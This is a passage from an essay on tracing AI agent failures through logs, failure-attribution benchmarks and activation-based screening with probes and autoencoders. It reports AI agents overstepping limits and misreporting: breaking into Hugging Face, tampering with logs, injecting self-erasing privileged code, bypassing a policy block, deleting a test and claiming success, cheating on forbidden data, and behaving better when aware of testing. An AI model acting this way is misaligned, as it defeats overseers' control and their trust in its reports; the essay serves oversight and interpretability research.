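A rerun may not produce the token that the model originally chose, so an engineer could build an attribution graph for a choice that the model did not make in the original call.

Tokens can also change between calls. The harness usually reads the output of call 311 as text and sends it back as part of the next prompt, where the tokenizer splits it again. The prompt of call 312 may therefore contain different tokens from the output of call 311, even though the text is identical. The safest record is the token IDs of each call's prompt and output, taken from the serving software. If the agent looks at screenshots, the log also needs a copy of each image as the model received it, after any resizing.

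The attributes listed in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which have moved to the new repository, include no field for token IDs, the tokenizer's version or the numerical precision of the weights. Teams can add these as custom fields, which Wang recommends putting next to the standard ones rather than in place of them.

### The wrong weights, or slightly different arithmetic

A model's name may not identify its weights, because a provider can update the model without changing the name, or a team can fine-tune it and forget to rename it. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model the agent requested and the model that produced the response, which helps if the provider reports the second accurately. A team that runs a model on its own servers can identify the weights more reliably by logging a *hash* of the weight files, a short code computed from their contents that changes if the files do.

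You can trust a hash in an ordinary log only if you trust whoever wrote the log. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes a stricter option, an open specification from 2026 for hardware-backed records of what software an agent ran and which tools it used. OPAQUE, the company that developed it, points out that holding the weights doesn't prove that an approved model ran unmodified. An outside investigator may need such proof, but a hash is normally enough for an engineer debugging their own agent.

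*Quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, is another common source of mismatch. The quantised model often behaves much like the original, but its weights differ, and so do its activations. Researchers may well have trained a transcoder on the original model. Rerunning call 312 on the original would make the transcoder fit better, but the engineer would be studying a model that didn't delete the file.

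Reruns can still differ with the same tokens and weights because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. Suppose a chip kept only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. Adding the two 0.4s first would give 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a model does an enormous number of these sums.

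The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on its *batch size*, the number of requests it is processing together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations depending on how busy the server is. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one ranks first, so regeneration can give a different answer even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token.

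Recovering the activations from a log is less vulnerable to this. The rerun can't match the original rounding exactly, partly because it processes the output tokens together rather than one by one. But it uses the logged token at every position, so a near-tie between tokens can't change the text. The remaining differences should usually be small, though a feature just above its threshold in the original may fall just below it in the rerun. An explanation that relies on such a feature would be fragile anyway.

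*Mixture-of-experts* models are harder to rerun accurately because they send each token through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which blocks it goes through. The activations for that token may then differ by much more than a rounding error. Logging the chosen blocks would let the engineer force the same choices in the rerun.

If the serving software also logged the probability of each output token, the engineer can check for most of these problems at once by comparing those probabilities with the ones from the rerun. Slight differences throughout are probably due to rounding. Large differences suggest that some tokens are missing or wrong, or that the weights differ.

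### Who can rerun a call

The company that developed the model can do all of this if it keeps the tokens and the old weights. So can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own servers, because they control the weights and serving software and can log whatever they need.

A team that uses an open-weight model through a hosting company can download the weights, but it may not know whether the host quantised them, which template the host used or which token IDs the model produced. According to OpenTelemetry, the provider named on a span may not be the one that hosts the model, since some services forward requests to others. The team can rerun the call, but it will be less sure that it has recovered the original activations.

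A customer with only API access to a closed model can't recover the activations, however complete the log is. They could run the logged prompt through an open model, but any circuit they found would explain the open model's behaviour. If the provider had kept the data and was willing to help, it could find the call from its response ID.

### The fields a span needs

The list below is the minimum needed to recover the activations of a text-only call and place the call in its episode. A team that also wants to regenerate outputs should record the sampling settings, the seed and the serving software version as well.

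| Field | Why the span needs it | Standard OpenTelemetry field? |
|---|---|---|
| Span ID, parent ID, start and end times | To place the call in the episode | Yes |
| Tool-call IDs | To match the call's output to the tools it started | Yes |
| Token IDs of the full prompt, after the template | To give the model exactly the same input | No, only opt-in text |
| Token IDs of the full output, including reasoning | To recover activations beyond the prompt | No, only opt-in text and token counts |
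| Hash of the weight files, including any fine-tuning | To find the same model | No, only the model's name |
| Numerical precision, including any quantisation | To run the weights as the server ran them | No |
| Tokenizer version | To turn token IDs back into readable text | No |

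## Finding the suspect call from the log

With a complete log, an engineer could rerun any of the 400 calls in the invented episode, but studying them all would take far too long, so they need a short list. Most published methods get one by asking a language model where in the log the run went wrong. In 2025, models used this way rarely identified the right step. Newer methods do better, but on real failures they still miss it about half the time or more.

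### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, wrote the usual definition of the decisive step as a formula. Let Z be 1 for an episode that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, and write τ for the original episode. To get the corrected version τ(t), replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the episode continue. The decisive step is then

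t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0 }

Several steps can pass this test. In the invented episode, correcting either call 140 or call 312 saves the file, but call 140 comes first, so it is the decisive step.

"Let the episode continue" makes more sense if it means letting the model carry on as it normally would. This is closer to how Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) word the definition in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* than to the version from Zhang and colleagues, who assume that the later actions adjust so that they are correct too. Taken literally, that assumption makes almost any early slip decisive, because fixing a typo at call 20 would also make the rest of the run flawless.

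But a rerun's outcome is partly random because the model samples its outputs. A proper test of call 140 would restart the episode there many times, half with a corrected plan and half with the original, and compare how often the file survives. Each restart takes 260 calls, so 40 restarts take 10,400. Testing every call in the episode once would take about 80,000. The experts who labelled Zhang and colleagues' benchmark read the logs and used their judgement instead.

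Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition. For them the decisive step is the point of no return:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

At call 140 the failure is not yet inevitable, because the agent could notice the user's instruction in any of the next 171 calls and drop the file from the plan. It becomes inevitable when the agent deletes the file at call 312, so that call is the decisive step under this definition. If the project has a backup, the agent could still restore the file after call 312, and the decisive step would come later.

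Chen and colleagues also consider which component was supposed to catch the mistake. In their example, one agent invents a fact at step t, and a fact-checking verifier misses it at step t + 2. They blame the verifier. If the harness in the invented episode had used call 200 to check the plan against the user's instructions, an annotator might well choose that call. The formula doesn't quite support that choice, since a later call could still have saved the file after a bad review. The labels therefore depend partly on what the annotators think each component was for.

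Calls 140 and 312 are both worth tracing, so an engineer should probably keep both on the short list. Tracing call 140 could show why the model wrote a plan that ignored the instruction, and tracing call 312 could show why it didn't notice the conflict at its last chance. Because a single failure can have more than one call worth tracing, scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

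### Three ways to question a judge

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures, each with a language model as the judge.

The judge can read the task and the whole log at once, then name an agent, a step and a reason. The invented episode's log is about 200,000 tokens long if it contains only the agents' outputs.

In a step-by-step search, the judge reads the log up to step 1 and decides whether that step contains a harmful error, then reads up to step 2, and so on until it flags a step. It rereads everything each time, so the number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the number of steps. Reaching call 140 would take about 4.9 million tokens, and reaching call 400 about 40 million. A single false alarm also ends the search. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, it has only about a 25% chance of reaching call 140.

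Repeated halving uses fewer tokens. The judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on until one step is left. For a log of 400 calls, this takes about nine judgements and fewer than 400,000 tokens.

Programmers use binary search to find the change that broke a piece of software. They test the version in the middle of the history and use the result to choose which half to search next. This works if the software stays broken once it breaks. The point of no return has the same property, because if every continuation from step 312 fails, so does every continuation from step 313. Binary search would therefore find it, if you could test whether the episode was still recoverable at each midpoint.

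The counterfactual definition has no such property. Correcting call 140 saves the file, correcting call 200 does nothing because it contains no mistake, and correcting call 312 also saves the file. A test at the midpoint therefore wouldn't show which half to search. In practice the judge doesn't run a test, but guesses from the text which half looks worse. In the invented episode, it first chooses between calls 1–200, which include a plausible-looking plan, and calls 201–400, which include the deletion of a file the user wanted to keep. If it chooses the second half because the damage there is obvious, it can no longer find call 140.

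The judge has to be right nine times in a row, so at 90% accuracy per judgement it finds the right call only 39% of the time, if the errors are independent. Finding it 90% of the time would require nearly 99% accuracy per judgement. Halving also works poorly when a run contains several mistakes, or when the agent keeps repeating the same steps and no single step looks wrong. And once the judge has discarded half of the log, it can't use anything in that half to understand the rest.

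### The 2025 baseline

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed runs on questions that require web research and other tool use. Teams of agents that a program assembled automatically produced 126 of them, and those logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps. The first group's label, "algorithm-generated", refers to how the teams were assembled; the failures are real.

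Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before they discussed them. The guidelines also required them to choose an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. Some labels may therefore be wrong, so a method's score against them is an imprecise measure of its accuracy.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the best average accuracy was 53.5% at naming the agent, achieved by reading the whole log, and 14.2% at naming the step, achieved by going step by step. On the short logs, a judge that read the whole log named the right step about 13% of the time, below the 19% expected from random guessing. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero for all three procedures.

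A judge that misses by a few steps can still be useful, because the engineer can rerun the neighbouring calls as well. On the Magentic-One logs, Zhang and colleagues also counted near misses as correct:

| Allowed distance from the labelled step | Whole log | Step by step | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 4.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| ±1 step | 12.1% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| ±3 steps | 30.2% | 18.1% | 22.4% |
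| ±5 steps | 43.1% | 33.6% | 36.2% |

The judge that reads the whole log is the least accurate at finding the exact step but the most accurate at getting close to it. Allowing five steps either way gives a manageable shortlist of eleven calls, but it includes the right call only 43% of the time. Even that figure is inflated, because some of these logs are so short that eleven steps cover most of the run.

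Zhang and colleagues also combined two procedures. The judge read the whole log to choose an agent, then went step by step through only that agent's actions. This raised exact accuracy on the Magentic-One logs to 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens per log, compared with 17,000 for reading the whole log once. In a staged search like this, the judge can't find the right step if it chooses the wrong agent in the first stage.

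### Showing the judge what each agent read

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the prompt it was answering. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably name the decisive step from such a log. The invented episode has the same problem, because you can't tell from the outputs alone whether the model at call 140 ignored the user's instruction or never received it.

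The TraceElephant benchmark records every step's input and output, along with the agents' settings and the code needed to run the system again. It has 220 real failures from three systems, including 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Annotators agreed reasonably well before discussing their labels, scoring 0.64 for step labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

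GPT-4o identified the right step 16% of the time when it read only the outputs and 28% when it read everything. Its accuracy rose slightly, to 30.3%, when it could browse the log with tools that let it list all the outputs and then open the full input of selected steps. The invented episode would more or less require browsing, because its prompts total 4 million tokens. For all these scores, the judge was given the right answer to the task or told whether the tests passed. Without that information, the browsing judge scored 26.1%.

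Halving did poorly here too, at 12.9%. Going step by step reached only 16.7%, although it had been the best method for finding steps on Who&When. Chen and colleagues think this is because their logs contain more steps and the judge's later prompts become too long. If so, going step by step would probably also do poorly on a run of 400 calls.

Chen and colleagues also tried checking the judge's answers by rerunning the system. The judge proposes up to three suspect steps and describes what each should have produced. For each suspect step, the software replays the run up to that step, changes the step's input to steer the model away from the mistake, and watches the next three steps. This raised accuracy to 33.3%. But the check isn't a full test under either definition of the decisive step, because the replay stops long before the episode ends. In the invented episode, it would show that call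 140 can write a better plan, but it would stop 169 calls before the deletion. They chose the three-step limit because longer replays add random variation and many runs would fail even after the correction.

On Magentic-One, the judge also did much worse on early mistakes, finding only 8% of the decisive steps that came early in the run but 52% of those that came late. An early planning error may have no visible effect until much later, whereas a late error often leaves obvious evidence nearby. The mistake in the invented episode is the early kind, which the judge is worst at finding.

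### Following the error backwards

A judge can also follow the flow of information instead of looking for suspicious text. Liao and colleagues first use a language model to find the step where the failure becomes visible and to draw a graph of which steps used information from which others. They trace back through this graph from the visible failure, then forwards again, marking where each error enters, spreads or gets corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which the agents keep trying the same thing without progress. The two searches produce at most four candidates, and the model judges, without rerunning anything, which correction would have saved the run.

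On Who&When, with outputs only and no access to the right answers, this procedure identified the right step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One logs and 50.0% of the short ones. Prompting with the whole log scored 5.2% and 15.9% in the same comparison. The judge was still GPT-4o, so most of the improvement over the 2025 results must come from the procedure. Three newer open-weight models did worse with this procedure, scoring around 40% on the short logs. The prompts and rules may be particularly suited to GPT-4o or to this benchmark.

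The approach looks promising for the invented episode because the delete command depends on the plan, so a backward trace should reach call 140. But the trace has to start from the right place. Liao and colleagues look for a final answer in the last five steps of the log. If the agent closes by saying that the project is tidy and doesn't mention the settings file, a trace from that message might never pass through the deletion.

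Asking a better model directly may have closed much of the gap. Zheng and colleagues prompted several models directly as a baseline for their circuit-based method, and the best of these scored slightly higher than Liao and colleagues' procedure.

*AgentTrace*, a tracing method that shares its name with the logging framework mentioned earlier, doesn't use a language model at all. It links actions in the log that follow one another, exchange messages or share data. Starting from the error, it collects the earlier actions that lead to it and gives each action v a score:

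score(v) = 0.70 · position + 0.20 · structure + 0.05 · content + 0.03 · flow + 0.02 · confidence

The position term covers where the action comes in the run and how far it is from the error. The structure term covers how the action connects to other actions. The remaining terms use signs such as the word "error" in the text or a switch between agents. The right action ranked first in 94.9% of cases and in the top three in 98.4%, with about 0.12 seconds of computing per log.

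Those numbers would solve the problem if they held up on real logs, but I don't expect them to. All 550 test cases are synthetic runs of 8 to 15 actions, and the generator put 60% of the bugs at steps 2 or 3. Position alone gave 87.3% accuracy. Early decisions may really cause more failures, and Chen and colleagues also found that failures clustered early in two of their three systems, but a real run doesn't come with one deliberately inserted bug. It's also hard to see how position could be so informative, because the position score is an average that includes both an action's place in the order and one minus that place, which cancel out.

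### Learning from labelled failures

Another option is to train a small model on labelled failures. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) converts the text of each step into a list of numbers and connects each step to its neighbours. The model treats earlier and later neighbours differently, because earlier steps help show whether a step was wrong and later steps show its effects. It also uses information about the agent that acted, and it outputs a probability of fault for each step. The model has fewer than 10 million parameters, far fewer than a language model, and runs on an ordinary desktop graphics card.

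Jiang and colleagues trained it on 3,208 runs from TracerTraj, a dataset labelled by replaying runs and deliberately inserting faults. It named the right step in 63.3% of 790 test runs from the same dataset, but in only 20.1% of runs from Who&When, without further training. The method might work well for a team that runs the same agent every day and has thousands of labelled failures, but most teams don't have those labels.

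The small model works better as an assistant to a larger judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight language model, scored 22.3% on Who&When by itself and 43.5% when its prompt included the small model's probabilities. Out of 184 logs, the judge alone got 41 right, the small model alone got 37, and the combination got 80. That is more than the 78 they would have covered between them if they had never been right about the same log. This is possible because the prompt gives the judge a probability for every step, so it can choose a step that neither model ranked first on its own. Still, the improvement is surprisingly large, and somebody should repeat the experiment before relying on it.

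The results so far are easiest to compare side by side:

| Method | What it reads | Test cases | Failures | Right step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step | Outputs | Who&When, 184 logs | Real | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, browsing judge | Inputs, outputs, settings | TraceElephant, 220 logs | Real | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with replay | The same, plus a runnable system | TraceElephant | Real | 33.3% |
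| Liao and colleagues | Outputs | Who&When | Real | 32.8% on Magentic-One, 50.0% on short logs |
| Jiang and colleagues, trained model | Step text, agent roles | TracerTraj, 790 logs | Replayed and inserted faults | 63.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, no retraining | Step text, agent roles | Who&When | Real | 20.1% |
| *AgentTrace* | Actions and the links between them | 550 generated runs | Synthetic | 94.9% |

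These numbers all measure the accuracy of a single guess, but a staged search can still succeed if the right call is fourth on a list of five, because the next stage can find it there. Liao and colleagues reduce each log to at most four candidates, and in one experiment Jiang and colleagues pass the top five or ten steps to a language model, but both give results only for the final answer. Since Liao and colleagues choose the answer from the candidates, the right step must be among them at least 33% of the time on Magentic-One and 50% on the short logs. The true recall, or how often the list includes the right step, could be much higher. It would be easy to measure, and it matters more for a staged search than a few more points of accuracy on the first guess.

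### An investigation with too much to read

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the company Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the research nonprofit METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigate what the agents had done and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices.

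In *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, Shivam reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one minute each would take one person nearly 1,200 hours, not counting the agents' full logs.

So the investigators had to filter the data. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the scope to the week of the attack, although the wider incident lasted about two months. Within that week, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search the data. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

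They also sampled 30 agents' runs and found that nine had received assignments that led back to one agent, which had been handing out work to the others. If the sample was random, the true share is probably between 15% and 50%. Thirty runs are enough to show that a behaviour is common, but too few to find rare ones reliably. If 1% of the agents did something, a random sample of that size would miss it about three times out of four.

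GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, was one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators found it unreliable for this kind of work. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. Any judge that reads only logs could have this weakness, because an agent's log is full of the agent's own explanations. The benchmarks probably don't test for it much, because they consist of agents failing at research questions and software repairs, with little reason to mislead anyone.

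The logs may not be trustworthy either. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title as the full report, mentions that the agents tried to tamper with logs while trying to fool the test's scorer. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports second-hand that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. No judge can reliably find the decisive step in a fake record. A log that the serving software writes somewhere the agents can't reach would be much safer.

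The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but Mother Jones quotes them as "not confident we would have detected it". METR has called for deeper investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Reading the logs more carefully won't answer these questions, because the answers depend on the training history and on how the models behave in situations the logs don't contain.

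## Screening calls by the model's internal activations

A judge that reads the log can only find problems that show up in the text. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of how Anthropic tested one of its models, similarly criticizes monitors that read a model's written reasoning for missing any reasoning that isn't written down. The problem may be growing. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, ranked that model among the most capable the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

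In the invented episode, the plan at call 140 could be a neat list of twenty old files, with a sensible reason for deleting each one. A judge might read it and find nothing wrong. But an engineer who saw a strong signal for rule-breaking in the model's activations as it wrote the line about the settings file would have a reason to examine the call, even if nobody had noticed that the plan conflicted with an earlier instruction.

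### Probes and feature scores

The cheapest way to look for such a signal is a *linear probe*, which multiplies the activations at one layer and token by a fixed list of weights and adds up the results:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is a direction that stands for the concept, and b is a constant. A researcher can find w by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as an agent breaking a rule and an agent following it. The researcher then runs the model on both sets and subtracts the average activations of one set from those of the other. The classifier that predicted the web agent's errors is also a probe.

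In many sparse autoencoders, a feature's score comes from almost the same sum:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · a + bᵢ)

The autoencoder learns thousands or millions of directions, called features, without labels, so no one has to write training prompts for each one. Someone still has to work out which features match the concept. The features usually describe single tokens, but Der and colleagues train their autoencoder on whole turns.

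For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, the rough cost of screening one token is:

| Operation | Multiplications | Share of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass through the model | 8 billion | 100% |
| One probe, or one feature | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
| Autoencoder with 65,536 features | 268 million | 3% |

The rerun that produces the activations takes nearly all the computing. It is unnecessary if the serving software calculates the score while the agent is running. Storing one score per token for the whole invented episode takes about 8 megabytes, compared with 1.1 terabytes for the activations.

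Building an attribution graph takes far more compute than screening. A graph for one output token needs about 8,000 backward passes, even with the greedy method, while rerunning the invented episode takes 400 forward passes, one per call. Even if a backward pass took only a tenth as much compute as a forward pass, one graph would take twice as much as screening all 400 calls.

The engineer still has to combine thousands of token scores into one score for the call. Taking the highest makes sense because a decision may occupy only a few tokens, but it tends to give longer texts higher scores even when they are harmless. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless call with 500 output tokens then has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which rises to 65% if its 10,000 prompt tokens are scored too. Scoring only the output avoids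 most of these false alarms.

### Screening transcripts from training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a screen of this kind. The company applied it to transcripts from the model's own training. The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The pipeline then had five steps:

1. An automated system wrote contrasting pairs of texts for a list of concepts and found the features that matched them. The list included deception, distress, unsafe behaviour, awareness of being tested, and *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers added other features they had noticed in individual transcripts.
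2. They periodically sampled transcripts from the later phase of training and recorded the highest activation of the features in each one.
3. They flagged a transcript if its highest activation fell in the 99th percentile, compared with a reference set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which a feature was active for a dull reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing fiction about it.
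5. They filtered the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

The third step may not be very selective. If each feature has its own threshold, each one flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. Fifty unrelated features would together flag about 39% of them, so the later steps would have to do much of the filtering. Anthropic describes some of what the pipeline found but gives no error rates, so we don't know its recall.

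In one flagged episode, the task involved deleting files, but a bug left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it considered doing this, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The model's solution was valid, so a judge looking for the step that ruined the episode would have found nothing. Anthropic worried that rewarding a model in training for getting around an implied restriction, while it represents doing so as wrong, could encourage it to ignore other restrictions.

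Anthropic reports a clearer gap between a stated reason and the internal evidence from its staff's use of the model for coding. An early version lacked permission to edit some files, so it injected code into a configuration file that would run with higher privileges. It made the code remove itself afterwards and added a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation were active as it ran the clean-up. A judge might have accepted the comment's plausible reason, but the model had also called its approach "sneaky" in the text, so a careful judge could have caught this case from the log.

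In another coding session, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing a different problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer, then used the answer without disclosing this. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active once it had seen the answer. This suggests that the model found the answer by accident and began cheating afterwards, so an engineer should trace the later call. The absence of worrying features during the search is weaker evidence than the later activity, because the autoencoder may lack the right feature. Anthropic has not observed this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

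Unlike a log search, which uses text to decide which activations to examine, the training pipeline starts with activations and uses them to choose which text people read. Screening everything makes sense for developers during training because the model is already running on their own machines. It can also find episodes no log judge would have flagged. Anthropic never used the feature activations as a training signal, which was probably wise. Training against them could teach a model to misbehave without activating those features, and the screen would stop working.

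### Turning activations into text

Screening activations can only detect concepts that have a probe or a feature. In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic found active features for knowingly breaking rules but none for how a grader might react. A different tool that describes activations in words produced text about a grader at roughly 10% of the tokens. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder it used to find features was too small to have learned one for the grader's reaction.

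This tool is half of a *natural language autoencoder*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how to build one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations from one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activations. Training minimises the average squared error

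L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original list of activations, z is the text, AR(z) is the reconstruction, and E means the average over many tokens. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. Always guessing that average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbaliser has never received activations as input. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tune both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activations. This raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips.

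This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could, for instance, end up using a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The explanations mentioned the language long before the model used it, as though the user were secretly a Russian speaker. This led the team to search for faulty training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English paired with answers that had not.

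Another case from the audit comes close to a small staged search. An automated behavioural test found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one example, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had already worked out the answer before using the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then built an attribution graph, in which an "ends in 91" feature from the earlier calculation outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. They used the behavioural test to find the case, the explanations to form a hypothesis and the graph to check it, although the transcript was very short and they had no long log to search.

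### Signs that the model recognises a test

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 includes a section on estimating the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. The best-known results are in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers. The explanations showed signs of this awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, but in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. Real coding sessions may be a better comparison for a coding benchmark than these conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the signs in 2 of 50 sessions (4%) from Anthropic's internal use, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

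These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 explanations indicated awareness. If such explanations were scattered at random, a 26% share of transcripts would correspond to about 0.6% of tokens, and checking 500 tokens per transcript would raise the share of transcripts to 95%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare one test or condition with another.

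Random sampling can also miss the important tokens. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, yet the explanations showed less awareness of this than its text. The 50 sampled tokens seem to have rarely come from the relevant passage. If that passage is 20 tokens long in a response of 5,000, the sample misses it about 82% of the time.

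### Explanations that may be invented

The verbaliser sometimes produces false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the verbaliser's claims with the original text and found that broad themes were more reliable than names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

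They can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, because there is no text to compare them with. For awareness of being tested, they changed things that should affect it. Adding an "evaluation" direction to the activations increased the awareness shown in the explanations, and subtracting the direction reduced it. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the awareness shown or left it the same, though some of the differences were within the noise.

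These results are good evidence that the explanations reflect something real, but any single explanation could still be wrong. The verbaliser is a language model, so it could add a plausible motive that isn't in the activations. If it described call 312 as "deleting the file despite the user's wishes", that might reflect the model's internal state, or it might just be a plausible guess about why someone would delete a file.

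The method also takes too much compute to use as a first filter, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it explains. Explaining only the 480 output tokens of call 312 would take 240,000 tokens, more than the agent wrote in the whole episode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An engineer could scan all 400 calls with probes and use the verbaliser on only a few passages.

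### Starting from the log again

By July 2026, Anthropic was using these tools in the order of a staged search. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, behavioural monitors first flag worrying transcripts. A Claude-based investigator then reads each transcript along with explanations of the model's activations, looking for places where the explanations conflict with the stated reasoning or contain something the text leaves out. Claude groups the findings, and people review them.

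One of these findings closely resembles the invented episode. The model tried to delete rows from a live database table, and a policy block stopped it. Its written reasoning listed two options, using a workaround or handing the job back to the user, and it used the workaround without asking. The explanations from just before it acted suggested that it represented the user as having already approved the deletion, but the transcript contains no such approval. This possible reason for the workaround doesn't appear in the log, and it could help an engineer choose a fix.

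In another case, the model was checking expenses and noticed that it might count one receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The explanations contained phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient", though the task hadn't mentioned a grader. The model's final answer counted the receipt twice and didn't include the note.

Anthropic ran most of this analysis on an early version of Opus 5, so the findings may not describe the released model. It also told the investigator, a language model, to look for mismatches, which may well lead it to find some that aren't there. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern about the earlier model's tests, where evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. In the Opus 5 pipeline, Claude models produced the transcripts, explained the activations,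 investigated them and sorted the results before anyone reviewed them. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also has a section on model internals, so Anthropic has kept this kind of analysis in its release process.

### Whether to stop before circuits

An engineer who can answer a question with a simple signal doesn't need a circuit. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team argues that researchers should try simple tools first and judge them by whether they help with a concrete task. One of its examples comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on a safety evaluation, but the testers suspected that it had recognised the test. When they subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, which showed without a circuit that the original score was too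 favourable.

The language-switching problem also supports this view, since researchers used the explanations to find the faulty data without tracing a circuit. Even simpler methods sometimes work better than looking inside the model. Anthropic had little success finding the internal changes that made some of Mythos Preview's bad behaviors more common during training, but in some cases it found the cause just by searching the training data for matching phrases and commands.

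The main objection to stopping early is that a signal shows what the model represents, which may not be what caused its output. In one episode, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Anthropic tested the feature's effect by *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs. Weakening the feature and strengthening it both reduced the search for credentials. With the feature weakened, the model did the task by ordinary means, and with it moderately strengthened, the model more often refused to continue. If this feature were active at call 312, an engineer could not tell from its score whether it had made the deletion more or less likely.

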